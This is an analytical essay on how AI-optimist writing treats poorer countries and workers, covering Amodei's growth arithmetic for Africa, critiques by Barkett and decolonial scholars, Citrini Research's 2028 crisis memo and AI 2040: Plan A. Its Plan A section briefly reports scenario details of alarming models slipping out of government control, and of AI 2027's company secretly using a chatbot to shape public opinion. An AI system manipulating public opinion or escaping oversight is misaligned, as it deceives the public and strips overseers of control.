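The World Bank puts GDP per head in 2024 at roughly $1,500 in sub-Saharan Africa and $13,300 in China at market exchange rates, so R, the ratio of China's figure to the region's, is about 8.9. At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, the figures are roughly $5,000 and $27,000, and R is about 5.4. The region's population grows by about 2.5 per cent a year, so 20 per cent annual growth in total GDP would raise GDP per head by about 17 per cent a year.

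| Growth in total GDP | Measure | Years, ignoring population growth | Years, with population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | Market exchange rates | 12 | 14 |
| 20% a year | Purchasing power | 9 | 11 |
| 10% a year | Market exchange rates | 23 | 31 |
| 10% a year | Purchasing power | 18 | 24 |

So the claim holds only if we measure GDP at purchasing power parity, take the top of his range and ignore population growth. Five years is too short on either measure, because 20 per cent annual growth multiplies GDP by only about 2.5 in that time. Using his rounder figure of $2,000 for the region reduces the time needed at market rates to between ten and twelve years. At 20 per cent growth, an error of a tenth in either GDP figure changes the time needed by only about half a year.

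I would not make much of this, since a few years either way hardly matter in an essay whose author says he is guessing. Amodei's claim that the same growth would lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current GDP of the United States is harder to support. Ten years of growth at 20 per cent multiplies GDP by 6.2, so a country would need about $12,000 a head today to reach the US figure of $75,000. India, at roughly $2,700, would reach about $17,000. More countries would reach the US level if GDP were measured at purchasing power parity.

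Amodei reaches his figure of 20 per cent annual growth by adding 10 per cent from better economic decisions to 10 per cent from the spread of technology. But the East Asian economies on which he bases the first 10 per cent grew partly by importing foreign technology, so the two halves overlap. He could reply that AI would produce much better technology than South Korea imported. If so, the East Asian record is no longer much of a precedent.

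The sum also takes for granted that a great many people in Africa will say yes:

- Finance ministries and central banks follow an AI's advice, and parliaments pass the budgets that come with it.
- Governments stick to export-led growth and resist living off their minerals, both of which Amodei credits for East Asia's success, through several elections and at least one commodity boom.
- Health ministries license new drugs quickly, and neighbouring states agree on gene drives, since mosquitoes cross borders.
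- Parents accept treatments that they may have reason to distrust.
- Local authorities and landowners give up land and water for power lines and data centres.
- Officials forgo the bribes that a building boom would offer them.
- Dockers, clerks and farmworkers put up with automation, or somebody pays them to.

If enough of these people refuse, growth slows. Amodei lists "constraints from humans" among the five things he says can limit what intelligence achieves. He treats these people as an obstacle, though some of them could bargain over the terms.

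### Barkett's reading of the two essays

Barkett studied the same two essays using critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how wording and omissions portray society and who has authority in it. Barkett chose them because Altman and Amodei were rivals with different reputations who wrote for the general public within weeks of each other, and each had a commercial reason to sound unlike the other.

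Barkett finds four rhetorical operations in both essays. In the "self-exemption move", the writer rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubled lifespan. "Teleological naturalization" presents AGI as the next step in history, although companies and investors chose to build it. Altman does this by placing an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. In "qualified acknowledgment", the writer admits a risk and then continues as before. Altman, for example, raises the loss of jobs and immediately observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. In "implicit indispensability", the writer presents their own company as necessary to the good future without mentioning that it has products to sell.

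Barkett argues that describing what AI could do for the world's most vulnerable people turns any delay into a choice to let them go on suffering, so critics have to justify themselves and the companies do not. Yet the people presented as beneficiaries had no part in deciding what to build or which risks to run. Because Altman's and Amodei's essays share this structure, Barkett concludes that it comes at least partly from the two companies' position, and not only from the personalities of the men who run them.

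The evidence for this is rather slight. It consists of one reader's interpretation of two texts, with no check on whether a second reader would find the same four operations. Barkett concedes that there is no comparable company without the pattern to test the explanation against, and that the study cannot show whether anybody believed the essays. The study therefore describes two attempts to establish a sociotechnical imaginary, which may or may not have worked.

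The reading is also uneven. Barkett writes that people in the developing world are the most prominent beneficiaries in both essays, but the evidence from Altman is his phrase about putting AI into as many hands as possible, which could equally refer to people in rich countries. The charge that admitted risks don't affect the argument doesn't fit Amodei's pages on poverty. Barkett's test is whether an admission of doubt narrows the claims that follow it, and Amodei's doubts do narrow his claims. He expects only about half of the health benefits to arrive, and he presents the growth figure as a dream rather than a prediction. The finding about authorship still holds, because even these modest promises are made without consulting the people they concern.

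### The decolonial critique

Decolonial theorists distinguish colonialism, the rule of one country over another, from coloniality, the patterns of power, ownership and knowledge that outlast it. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied the idea to AI in *Decolonial AI* (2020), when Mohamed and Isaac were working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One of their examples is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tested election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection laws were weaker than in Britain. They also criticise aid projects that treat recipients as people in need of rescue, and propose "reverse tutelage", in which the powerful learn from those they usually teach.

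Later writers have applied this kind of argument to AGI. They tend to make three independent claims together, about extraction, knowledge and whose future is being imagined.

An opinion piece in E-International Relations (2025) argues in strong terms that rich countries build AI by extracting cheap labour, minerals, land and water from poor ones, and keep most of the gains. It cites data workers in Kenya and India, cobalt miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and data centres that compete for water in countries such as Brazil and South Africa. An article from the Global Center on AI Governance, which runs an observatory on responsible AI in Africa, argues that Africa is already involved in AI, mostly in the tedious, badly paid and harmful parts of the work, although many Africans fear that AI will bypass the continent. It concludes that more advanced AI, including AGI, would need more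 of the same exploitation if built on the same terms.

Amodei's essay mentions neither data workers nor miners, and it is fair to criticize that omission. It is less clear that both groups would still be exploited in the future. AGI might no longer need people to label its data, which would end that kind of exploitation, along with the workers' wages and whatever leverage they had. Exploitation tied to minerals and land is more likely to continue, since powerful AI would presumably need more of both.

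Concern about extraction also explains why the two sides view data centres in Africa differently. Amodei includes them in his remedy, while the opinion piece in E-International Relations describes them as part of the harm. The piece also calls for technology transfer and AI infrastructure in the Global South, so the disagreement is over the terms. Amodei specified only that China should not own the data centres, and the critics want to know who would own them.

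The claim about knowledge starts from what counts as intelligence and who counts as a knower. The Zimbabwean scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, in *Epistemic Freedom in Africa* (2018), defends people's right to think and theorise from where they are, without treating Europe as the standard. Barkett draws on him for the contrast between the subjects of knowledge, who interpret the world, and its objects, whom others interpret. The Global Center on AI Governance applies a similar idea to the standard for AGI. In Zambia, people understand intelligence to include social responsibility as well as mental ability. AI companies measure something narrower, and research has found that language models' answers on psychological tasks most resemble those of people in rich Western countries. The article concludes that a machine built to exceed that standard could be unintelligent by other standards, and might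 help to erode them.

How people define intelligence matters more for some tasks than for others. A malaria vaccine will work or fail in Lusaka whatever definition people there use, but running the vaccination campaign takes knowledge of who trusts whom and which roads flood, and nobody has written most of that down. Amodei partly agrees, since he lists missing data among the limits on intelligence and doubts that any AI could plan an economy centrally, because so much of the relevant complexity has to be managed locally. If he is right, the AI finance minister he imagines should do worst in the countries with the fewest records, which are often the poorest.

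The Global Center on AI Governance traces the story of poor countries as beneficiaries back to President Harry Truman, who after the Second World War described much of the world as underdeveloped and prescribed more production and more Western science. On this view, every country was on a single path to Western industrial life, and poor countries were poor because they lacked the right knowledge. AGI continues the story by offering an unlimited supply of that knowledge from the same places as before.

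Amodei's essay treats poor countries as beneficiaries. He measures success by how soon Africa reaches China's current GDP per person and other developing countries pass that of the United States. He allows that not everyone will share his values, but writes that many different attempts to imagine a good world seem to end up roughly where his does. He suggests that experts in biology, economics and international relations could write a better version. He might well include Africans among them, but he doesn't say that the people whose future the essay describes should help write it.

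### What recipients might want

The obvious reply is that a mother whose child has malaria cares about the cure, not about who predicted it. If even half of what Amodei hopes for in health came true, it would do more good than any consultation could. It also seems odd to reject growth on behalf of people who want it. Critics should take these points seriously, and the Global Center on AI Governance does to some extent. Its article cites the scholar Sally Matthews, who argues that criticism of development must make room for Africans who want materially comfortable lives.

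Who supplies a cure can affect whether it reaches people, however. In 2003 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination for most of a year, amid rumours that Western countries had laced the vaccine with something to make girls infertile. The rumours were false, but there were earlier grounds for distrust. The drug company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on sick children in Kano in 1996, and families had sued. Polio spread from northern Nigeria to countries that had been free of it. Kano resumed vaccination after finding a supplier in Indonesia, another mostly Muslim country. Amodei expects this kind of opt-out to fade, but it happened in one of the campaigns he cites as a success, and ending it took a supplier people trusted as well as better scientific understanding.

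A second reply to the critique is that it misstates Amodei's position. He never says the benefits will spread unaided, and in 2026 he said they would not. The accusation that AI leaders offer a technical fix for a political problem therefore fits Altman, who proposes cheap computing, better than Amodei, who worries at length about corruption and distribution. Still, Amodei's solution to the political problem is more effort from companies, donors and Western governments, so the claim about whose future it is still applies to him in full.

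I think the most telling reply to the critics is that they seldom say which prediction they would change. In its article, the Global Center on AI Governance does dispute that AGI is close, citing scholars who attribute such claims to the financial interests of tech leaders, but that is only a reason to check the predicted dates. Otherwise the Center asks for different values and a wider range of imagined futures, which is reasonable but gives no reason to change Amodei's numbers.

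The critique could go further. If distrust and missing local knowledge slow delivery, then the estimate of half the health benefits in ten years is too high, and the shortfall should be worst for treatments that governments have to approve or communities have to accept collectively. Extraction would show up as a gap between GDP, which counts everything produced inside a country's borders, including profits that leave it, and gross national income, which counts only what residents receive. If foreigners own the data centres, the drug patents and the models, sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's present GDP per head on Amodei's schedule while its people still earned far less than the Chinese do now.

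## Workers as lost income in the 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis memo

A country can produce far more while most of its people earn little of the gain. That was a danger for African countries in Amodei's future, and in Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) it happens to office workers in the United States. The memo was published on 22 February 2026 but is written as if on 30 June 2028. It describes the previous two years, in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, replaced so many well-paid people that consumer spending fell sharply. This happens even though the agents do what their buyers ask. By 2028 the best of them are smarter than almost everyone at almost everything.

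Citrini Research analyses investments, and Fortune (2026) calls its founder, James Van Geelen, the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack. Alap Shah, an investment manager and co-author of the memo, came up with the idea for it. The memo is mainly a planning aid. They call it a scenario, not a prediction, and want it to make investors readier for an unlikely disaster. Software and finance stocks fell within days of its publication. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), that week's dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Noah Smith, in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* on his blog Noahpinion, suspected that traders had taken fright together, since the memo contained no news about the companies it named.

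### The loop

The story starts in late 2025, when AI coding tools become so good that one developer can copy a mid-sized supplier's business software in weeks. Customers demand discounts, software companies cut costs, and a loop begins:

1. Companies lay off office staff and spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. People who have lost their jobs spend less, and so do colleagues who fear they are next.
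3. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue.
4. To protect their profits, those companies buy more AI and lay off more staff.

AI keeps getting better and cheaper throughout the scenario, so each round goes further than the last. Citrini Research calls this a negative feedback loop "with no natural brake", though in engineering terms it is a positive feedback loop because it reinforces itself.

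In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall, which explains how AI spending can keep growing in a recession. Citrini Research also claims that every dollar saved on staff went into AI, but in this example only half of the $30 million saved went there, and the other half presumably became profit.

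White-collar layoffs reduce spending disproportionately because the top tenth of earners account for over half of American consumer spending. Citrini Research estimates that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. In the memo, a product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers.

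The damage then spreads to credit. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing, and some of the money came from households' life insurance savings. Software companies default in 2027, and markets crash that November. Mortgages then look risky, because lenders assumed that borrowers' incomes would stay roughly the same for up to thirty years. Tax revenue, most of which comes from people's earnings, falls just as more people need help.

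| Measure | Figure in the story |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10.2% in June 2028 |
| S&P 500 share index | 38% below its October 2026 peak of nearly 8,000, and heading for about 3,500 if the mortgage market cracks |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027, the highest since April 2020 |
| Labour's share of GDP | 46%, down from 56% in 2024 |
| Federal revenue | 12% below official projections in early 2028 |
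| House prices | Down 11% in a year in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle |

### Who acts in the story

Almost everything in the memo depends on what happens to workers' pay, but workers appear only as wages that employers stop paying and customers who stop spending. Of the four grades, affected population fits them better than constraint. A literal reading might allow constraint, because workers' lower spending pushes companies into the next round of cuts. But workers spend less because they have less money, or expect to have less, not because they are withholding it, and they gain nothing by it.

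| Actor | Part in the story | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Lay off staff and buy AI | Decider |
| AI companies | Grow rich as their products improve | Decider, though the memo never shows them deciding anything |
| Office workers and drivers | Lose jobs or pay, and spend less | Affected population |
| Unions | None | Absent |
| Protesters | Blockade two AI companies' offices | Affected population |
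| President and Congress | Consider bills to help displaced workers but pass none | Decider, by delay |
| State insurance regulators | Make life insurers raise capital or sell assets | Constraint |
| India | Loses software contracts and has a currency crisis | Affected population |
| The Philippines and other exporters of office services | None | Absent |

Citrini Research mentions workers' bargaining power once, saying that its erosion helped lower labour's share of GDP between 1974 and 2024. In the memo's 2028 scenario, nobody tries to rebuild it. This is conceivable, since few American office workers belong to unions, but somebody seems likely to try when unemployment reaches ten per cent among people used to being listened to.

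In May 2028, members of the protest movement Occupy Silicon Valley block the entrances to Anthropic's and OpenAI's San Francisco offices for three weeks. Their numbers are growing and they get more press coverage than the unemployment figures, but neither company changes course and no bill moves faster. With a presidential election five months away, at least one candidate would probably want their votes.

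Politicians are considering two proposals. The Transition Economy Act would pay displaced workers using borrowed money and a tax on AI computing. The more radical Shared AI Prosperity Act would give the public a share of the returns from AI and distribute it to households. The right calls the payments Marxism and warns that a tax would give China the lead, while the left fears that the industry will write the tax to suit itself. Citrini Research leaves open whether government could still prevent the worst, so government counts as a decision-maker even though it doesn't reach a decision.

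The memo covers India in one paragraph. India exports over $200 billion a year in IT services because its developers cost a fraction of what American ones do, but in the scenario AI agents cost little more than the electricity they use. Clients cancel contracts with TCS, Infosys and Wipro, the rupee falls 18 per cent in four months, and by early 2028 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has opened preliminary talks with New Delhi. This is an example of the problem Patel raised with Amodei, that cheap labour stops attracting foreign money once machines are cheaper. The Indian government does nothing in the scenario except talk to the IMF, and no Indian workers appear.

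### Automation as an employer's choice

Critics who study labour object to sentences such as "AI takes jobs" because they leave out the employer. A manager chooses to replace someone, and that choice depends on tax and employment law and on how much trouble the staff can make. Citrini Research mostly writes as if nobody chose. In its account, AI "got better and cheaper", companies' only alternative to using it was to "die slower", and the main problem is time.

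In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology has made most people richer only when workers had enough power to claim a share. They and David Autor apply this argument to AI in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that AI could extend people's judgement, create new tasks for them and help them learn faster. They think companies underinvest in such uses because of poor incentives, habits that are hard to break and a widespread ideology in favour of automation. Their nine policy directions include changes to the tax code, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise.

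Employers sometimes automate even when it wastes resources. Suppose a company pays someone $30 an hour who could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine does the same work for $25. The company saves $5 an hour by switching, but the economy loses $5, because the machine uses $25 of resources to free up a worker whose time is worth $20 elsewhere. MIT Economics' *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* reports on research that attributes about a fifth of the growth in American income inequality to automation used this way. Well-paid office staff like the Salesforce product manager are obvious targets for this kind of automation.

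The historian David Noble gave an older example in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and replayed them, and the other ran on programs that engineers wrote in an office. Noble argued that American manufacturers preferred the second partly because it moved control off the shop floor.

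The memo contains some evidence for this critique but doesn't use it. Citrini Research describes federal revenue as "essentially a tax on human time", which explains why revenue falls when people lose their jobs. But a tax on employing people also makes AI agents cheaper by comparison, so it is one cause of the layoffs, and one that Congress could change.

Acemoglu's numbers are not much more optimistic than the memo's. In an October 2026 interview covered by NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*, his worst case was a tripling of American unemployment over ten years, to about 12 per cent. Unlike Citrini Research, he says this will happen if businesses and policymakers do nothing, and that companies could design AI to make staff better at their jobs.

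The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that he can't tell what "pro-worker AI" means after reading a paper that claims to explain it. He has a point, because software that lets a nurse do some of a doctor's work is good for nurses and may be bad for doctors. A government that wanted to subsidise pro-worker AI would have to decide whether such software qualifies.

### Whether competition leaves a choice

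A more serious reply is that an employer who refuses to automate will lose out to one who automates. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the memo and asks why companies that can see the crash coming would not stop automating. In its model, each company saves money by replacing workers, but the sales lost when those workers stop spending are shared among all the companies in the market.

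In their illustrative example, converted to dollars, a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay through other work or benefits and would have spent half of the $70 not recovered on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten companies share the market equally, the one that automates loses $3.50 of this and its rivals lose $31.50. That company therefore gains $66.50, while the industry as a whole gains only $35. Each further task is harder to automate, so companies eventually stop, but in this example they automate 1.9 times as many tasks as would be best for them collectively, which leaves their owners as well as their workers poorer.

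In general, if ℓ is the industry's lost sales per automated task and N is the number of companies, each company ignores ℓ(1 − 1/N) of the sales lost when it automates a task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that basic income, retraining and profit-sharing do not remove this incentive to automate, though retraining and profit-sharing reduce it. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, or $31.50 in this example, would remove it. They admit that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad, and that their model covers one industry at one moment. They claim to have found a weakness in the economy and do not claim that a crisis is under way.

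They also say that bargaining can't solve the problem, but their argument concerns voluntary agreements, which companies could break without their rivals noticing. Some European governments extend a union agreement to every employer in an industry. Such an agreement would bind all the companies, and staff at each one would notice which coworkers were gone. Nothing in the model implies that this would fail.

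So competition partly excuses the individual chief executive, but it moves the decision to whoever makes the rules of competition. Shah seems to agree, since two days after the memo came out he was calling for a tax on gains from AI, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026).

For now, real companies also seem to have more room than those in the model to keep staff and stay in business. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) cites research by Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, who estimates that AI could already automate or assist with 41 per cent of work tasks. Most companies have been slow to use it that way, and only about a third of their experiments succeed. Fuller expects this to change as cheaper and more specialised agents arrive.

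### Economists' objections to the loop

*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht, 2026) criticises the memo's notion of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Every dollar of output is by definition somebody's income. When the company in the memo's example cuts its wage bill by $30 million, the money goes to AI suppliers and to its shareholders, who spend or invest it. The memo's boom in data centres is one such investment. *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a rebuttal from the large trading firm Citadel Securities, likewise points out that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

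That argument refutes the phrase, but it doesn't rule out the recession the memo describes. In the memo, real GDP starts to shrink in 2027, so output and spending fall together, which is consistent with accounting rules. Output also equalled income during the Great Depression. If wealthy owners want to save more than companies want to invest, output can fall until the two match, and nobody can tell from an accounting identity whether this will happen. Smith's more damaging point is that the memo has no explicit model of the economy, so a reader can't see why investment and lower interest rates fail to make up for lost wages.

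Albrecht also says that prices do act as a brake on the loop. When AI makes legal advice cheap, clients can spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to provide. He adds that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at caring for the sick. Using AI for care that would take a person one hour means forgoing coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave the caring to people.

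The comparative advantage argument shows that there would be work, but not that it would pay enough to live on. Citrini Research prices an agent at $200 a month. If an agent that cheap could do the work of ten carers, nobody would pay a human carer more than $20 a month. Comparative advantage protects wages only while AI is scarce enough to be expensive. Citadel Securities expects it to be that scarce, because replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than is used now, and the extra demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks.

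Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tries to supply the missing model. In this model, whether the loop dies out or explodes depends on how fast AI improves, how fast companies adopt it and how fast new kinds of work appear. These factors are sensible, but Chen's exact threshold for an explosion calls for caution because the formula in the main text implies that displacing workers faster makes the economy more stable, which is the opposite of Chen's conclusion.

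The economists' case is also partly political. Citadel Securities expects democracies facing mass displacement to change their taxes, spending and regulation, and lists "no fiscal response" among the conditions that a lasting slump would require. Its rebuttal gives voters influence that they lack in the memo. Citrini Research notes that the government ran deficits of 15 per cent during the pandemic, but thinks it could do so only because everyone expected the emergency to end.

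### Employment in 2026

The Harvard Gazette reported that American unemployment was around 4.1 per cent in September 2026. That is consistent with the memo, in which the headline rate also stays steady through 2026 and benefit claims surge in the third quarter of 2027. The better test so far is whether people are already losing jobs to AI in occupations whose work it can do, and researchers disagree about that.

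Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford find from payroll records that, by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. It came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause, as the Greek news site Newsit notes. The gap narrows when they allow for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use.

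Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same thing in the government's household survey and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

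These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in a shop lowers employment in programming but doesn't raise unemployment. Two other studies suggest that the difficulty is in finding work. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people took longer to find new jobs, not because they lost jobs faster. According to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*, the bank's economists estimated that workers whom AI had probably displaced since 2025 searched about a month longer than others who had lost their jobs. But the survey they used had no question about whether AI caused the job loss, so they inferred this from a worker's occupation and industry.

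Chen predicted that a hiring freeze would probably be the first sign of displacement and the hardest to detect. It is also the hardest to resist. Employees facing layoffs know who made the decision and can at least threaten to strike, but people a company never hired cannot strike, and most will never know that the job might have existed.

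## Workers and smaller states in AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, only about 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, yet the country is far richer than today. The government pays everybody a share of the income from the machines. In Citrini Research's memo, by contrast, unemployment of about 10 per cent wrecks the American economy. In *Plan A*, the United States and China have also agreed to delay superintelligence, AI far better than people at everything, from 2030 to 2040.

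The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a deal that its six authors think governments should make to avoid the outcomes forecast in *AI 2027*, human extinction or rule by a tiny group. Four of the six, including Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote *AI 2027*. The authors do not expect governments to make the deal, but they do predict what its effects would be. So it is fair to ask both whether anybody could bring the deal about and whether the 2030s would then go as they describe.

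AI 2040: Plan A draws on tabletop exercises, some of its authors' time at OpenAI, and talks with policymakers, staff at American AI companies, and specialists in national security and AI policy. Some of those policymakers may have come from poorer countries, but the listed sources include no unions or campaign groups.

### The deal

Scott Alexander wrote some passages of Plan A but is not a co-author. He explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he speaks only for himself. Together with *Executive summary*, a blogger's outline of the plan, his account gives roughly this sequence:

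1. In the late 2020s, several alarming new models convince the American government that it has lost control of AI. It will not slow down alone, because China would carry on.
2. The President proposes joint regulation, and in 2029 China agrees. Its leaders have similar fears and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.
3. Every country declares its AI chips, and the whole world stops training new models during long negotiations.
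4. The two powers license all new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each other's inspectors can enter.
5. Training resumes in the early 2030s, up to a limit on capability that both countries raise together. Companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.
6. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI about as able as the most brilliant people. Billions of copies work on making later systems safe.
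7. Around 2040, governments give trusted AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while people still run everyday policy. Superintelligence follows.

The United States and China each expect the other to cheat on their deal, so each needs a way to punish cheating. *AI 2040: Plan A* calls its answer "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If the United States broke the deal, China could stop the messages or bomb the data centres.

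Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade. Arms control agreements tend to collapse; the nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let somebody train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. And the AI Futures Project calculates that if China had hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips, it would need a little over a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

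### Where the political will comes from

AI 2040: Plan A mostly assumes that Washington would ask for China's agreement. Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America. Much work therefore went into explaining why China would agree, but Washington's decision to ask did not need the same kind of explanation.

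Voters have some influence before the deal. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a line from the scenario in which both presidential candidates keep getting asked about AI and try out increasingly dramatic ideas. The public constrains the candidates by forcing them to address AI, but its demand for dramatic action doesn't necessarily favour Plan A. The same reader thinks a candidate would do better by promising to take over the AI companies, which is simpler to explain than a treaty and which many voters would enjoy. The reader cites the United States' past ban on alcohol as evidence that the country can adopt drastic measures.

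Kokotajlo predicts that an American president will at some point panic about AI, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which relayed an interview with the *Washington Post*. He expects this to create an opening, and hopes ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then. If he is right, campaigners need to make the plan familiar before the scenario begins. They could find allies among the AI company employees who have called for a slower pace.

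They would also face opposition. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post on the forum LessWrong argued that the main political barriers would be a stock market crash when the pause began and the outcry from industry. Many American workers have retirement savings in stocks, so the crash would shrink their pensions even though the campaign was meant to protect their future income.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that *AI 2040: Plan A* treats the United States as if its president could simply give orders. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts hear claims about property and the constitution. *AI 2027*, by the same team, treated Congress and the courts as too slow to matter, but that reason hardly applies to a deal lasting more than ten years. The team seems to know how hard this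 is, since even in its own story governments carry out the plan imperfectly and only just in time.

Semafor's *View* (2026) compares the politics of Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside self-interest for the sake of humanity. Its writer asked Kokotajlo whether an optimistic message might sell better than fear. He replied that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling. But a plan usually changes when its supporters need allies. A union asked to campaign for Plan A would probably want a say in how fast jobs disappear, which is part of what the AI Futures Project has analysed.

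### An economy with little paid work

The plan delays superintelligence much more than it delays job loss. Thomas Larsen, the first-named author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The essay argues that more time would soften mass job loss and reduce the concentration of power. Yet *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a write-up of Kokotajlo's July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes output roughly doubling every year and 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. About 60 per cent of Americans aged 16 and over have a job today. A fall that large within about six years of the deal would be the fastest change in working life on record.

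The growth figures vary by year. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* gives 50 per cent for 2032 and notes that critics dispute how quickly new technology would spread and how much automated research would add. The launch post's commenter quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70 per cent a year, compounded. Doubling every year would make output grow 1,024-fold over the decade, so the doubling must describe only the fastest years.

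The government replaces wages with a "citizen's dividend". It starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033, rises with the production of computing power, and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

These sums are large even for this economy. Giving $25,000 to each of about 350 million people would take nearly $9 trillion, a little under a third of American GDP today. The 2035 dividend is 64 times as large, about $560 trillion, although an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in two years. Alexander warns that the dollar amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, so comparing them with GDP is rough at best. But the dividend clearly depends on computing power growing much faster than most other things, and a lower limit on chips would mean less money for everyone.

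The hardest period for workers would probably come before the payments become large. In 2033 a family of four would receive $100,000, if children are paid too, which is a good income. A single person who had earned $90,000 would get $25,000. The scenario's robots and factories would still need people to build and connect them in those years, so some of the people with the most reason to be angry might be able to delay the work. Alexander does not describe any of them trying to.

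According to Alexander, "the electorate" settles the question of income by adopting the dividend, so American voters are the ones who decide on this one point. AI forecasters and advisers help by persuading voters and politicians that good policies will work and that the alternative is mass poverty or rule by tech lords. In AI 2027, a company secretly uses a popular chatbot to improve the public's opinion of AI. Plan A has better protections against this, because many companies compete and publish their methods. Still, voters would be deciding how to divide the proceeds of AI on the advice of AI, when they had little left to bargain with except their votes.

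Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues against relying on dividends in general. In *On AI* (2026), he says that Silicon Valley promoted a universal basic income as a way to accept permanent joblessness, and that newer proposals for an AI dividend do the same. He wants the goal to be full employment. His main concern is the dignity of work, but jobs also give people leverage. Somebody who lives on a dividend can't strike and can only vote, protest or sue.

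Alaska, which Sperling mentions as a model for some of these proposals, shows that such payments can be cut. The state pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld his decision. Most Americans in Plan A would have no wages to supplement their payments, as most Alaskans did.

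### What other countries receive

Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that agree to follow the rules and get benefits in return. He says their membership is a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. He describes the terms as follows.

| Subject | What the other countries get |
|---|---|
| Seat | Observer status, at a date the two powers choose |
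| Vote or veto | Hardly a vote, and no veto |
| Computing power | Some data centres on their territory |
| Access to AI | The same models as everyone else, and published research |
| Payments | A share of future wealth from AI |
| Inspection | A part in monitoring the special economic zones where AI-driven industry grows; the inspection of data centres is mainly between the United States and China |

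Plan A gives poor countries more than AI 2027 does, and the access to published research could be very valuable. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders, so a firm in Bangalore or São Paulo could build on the same algorithms as OpenAI. Amodei's essays offered poor countries cures and investment, with conditions, but no comparable access to research.

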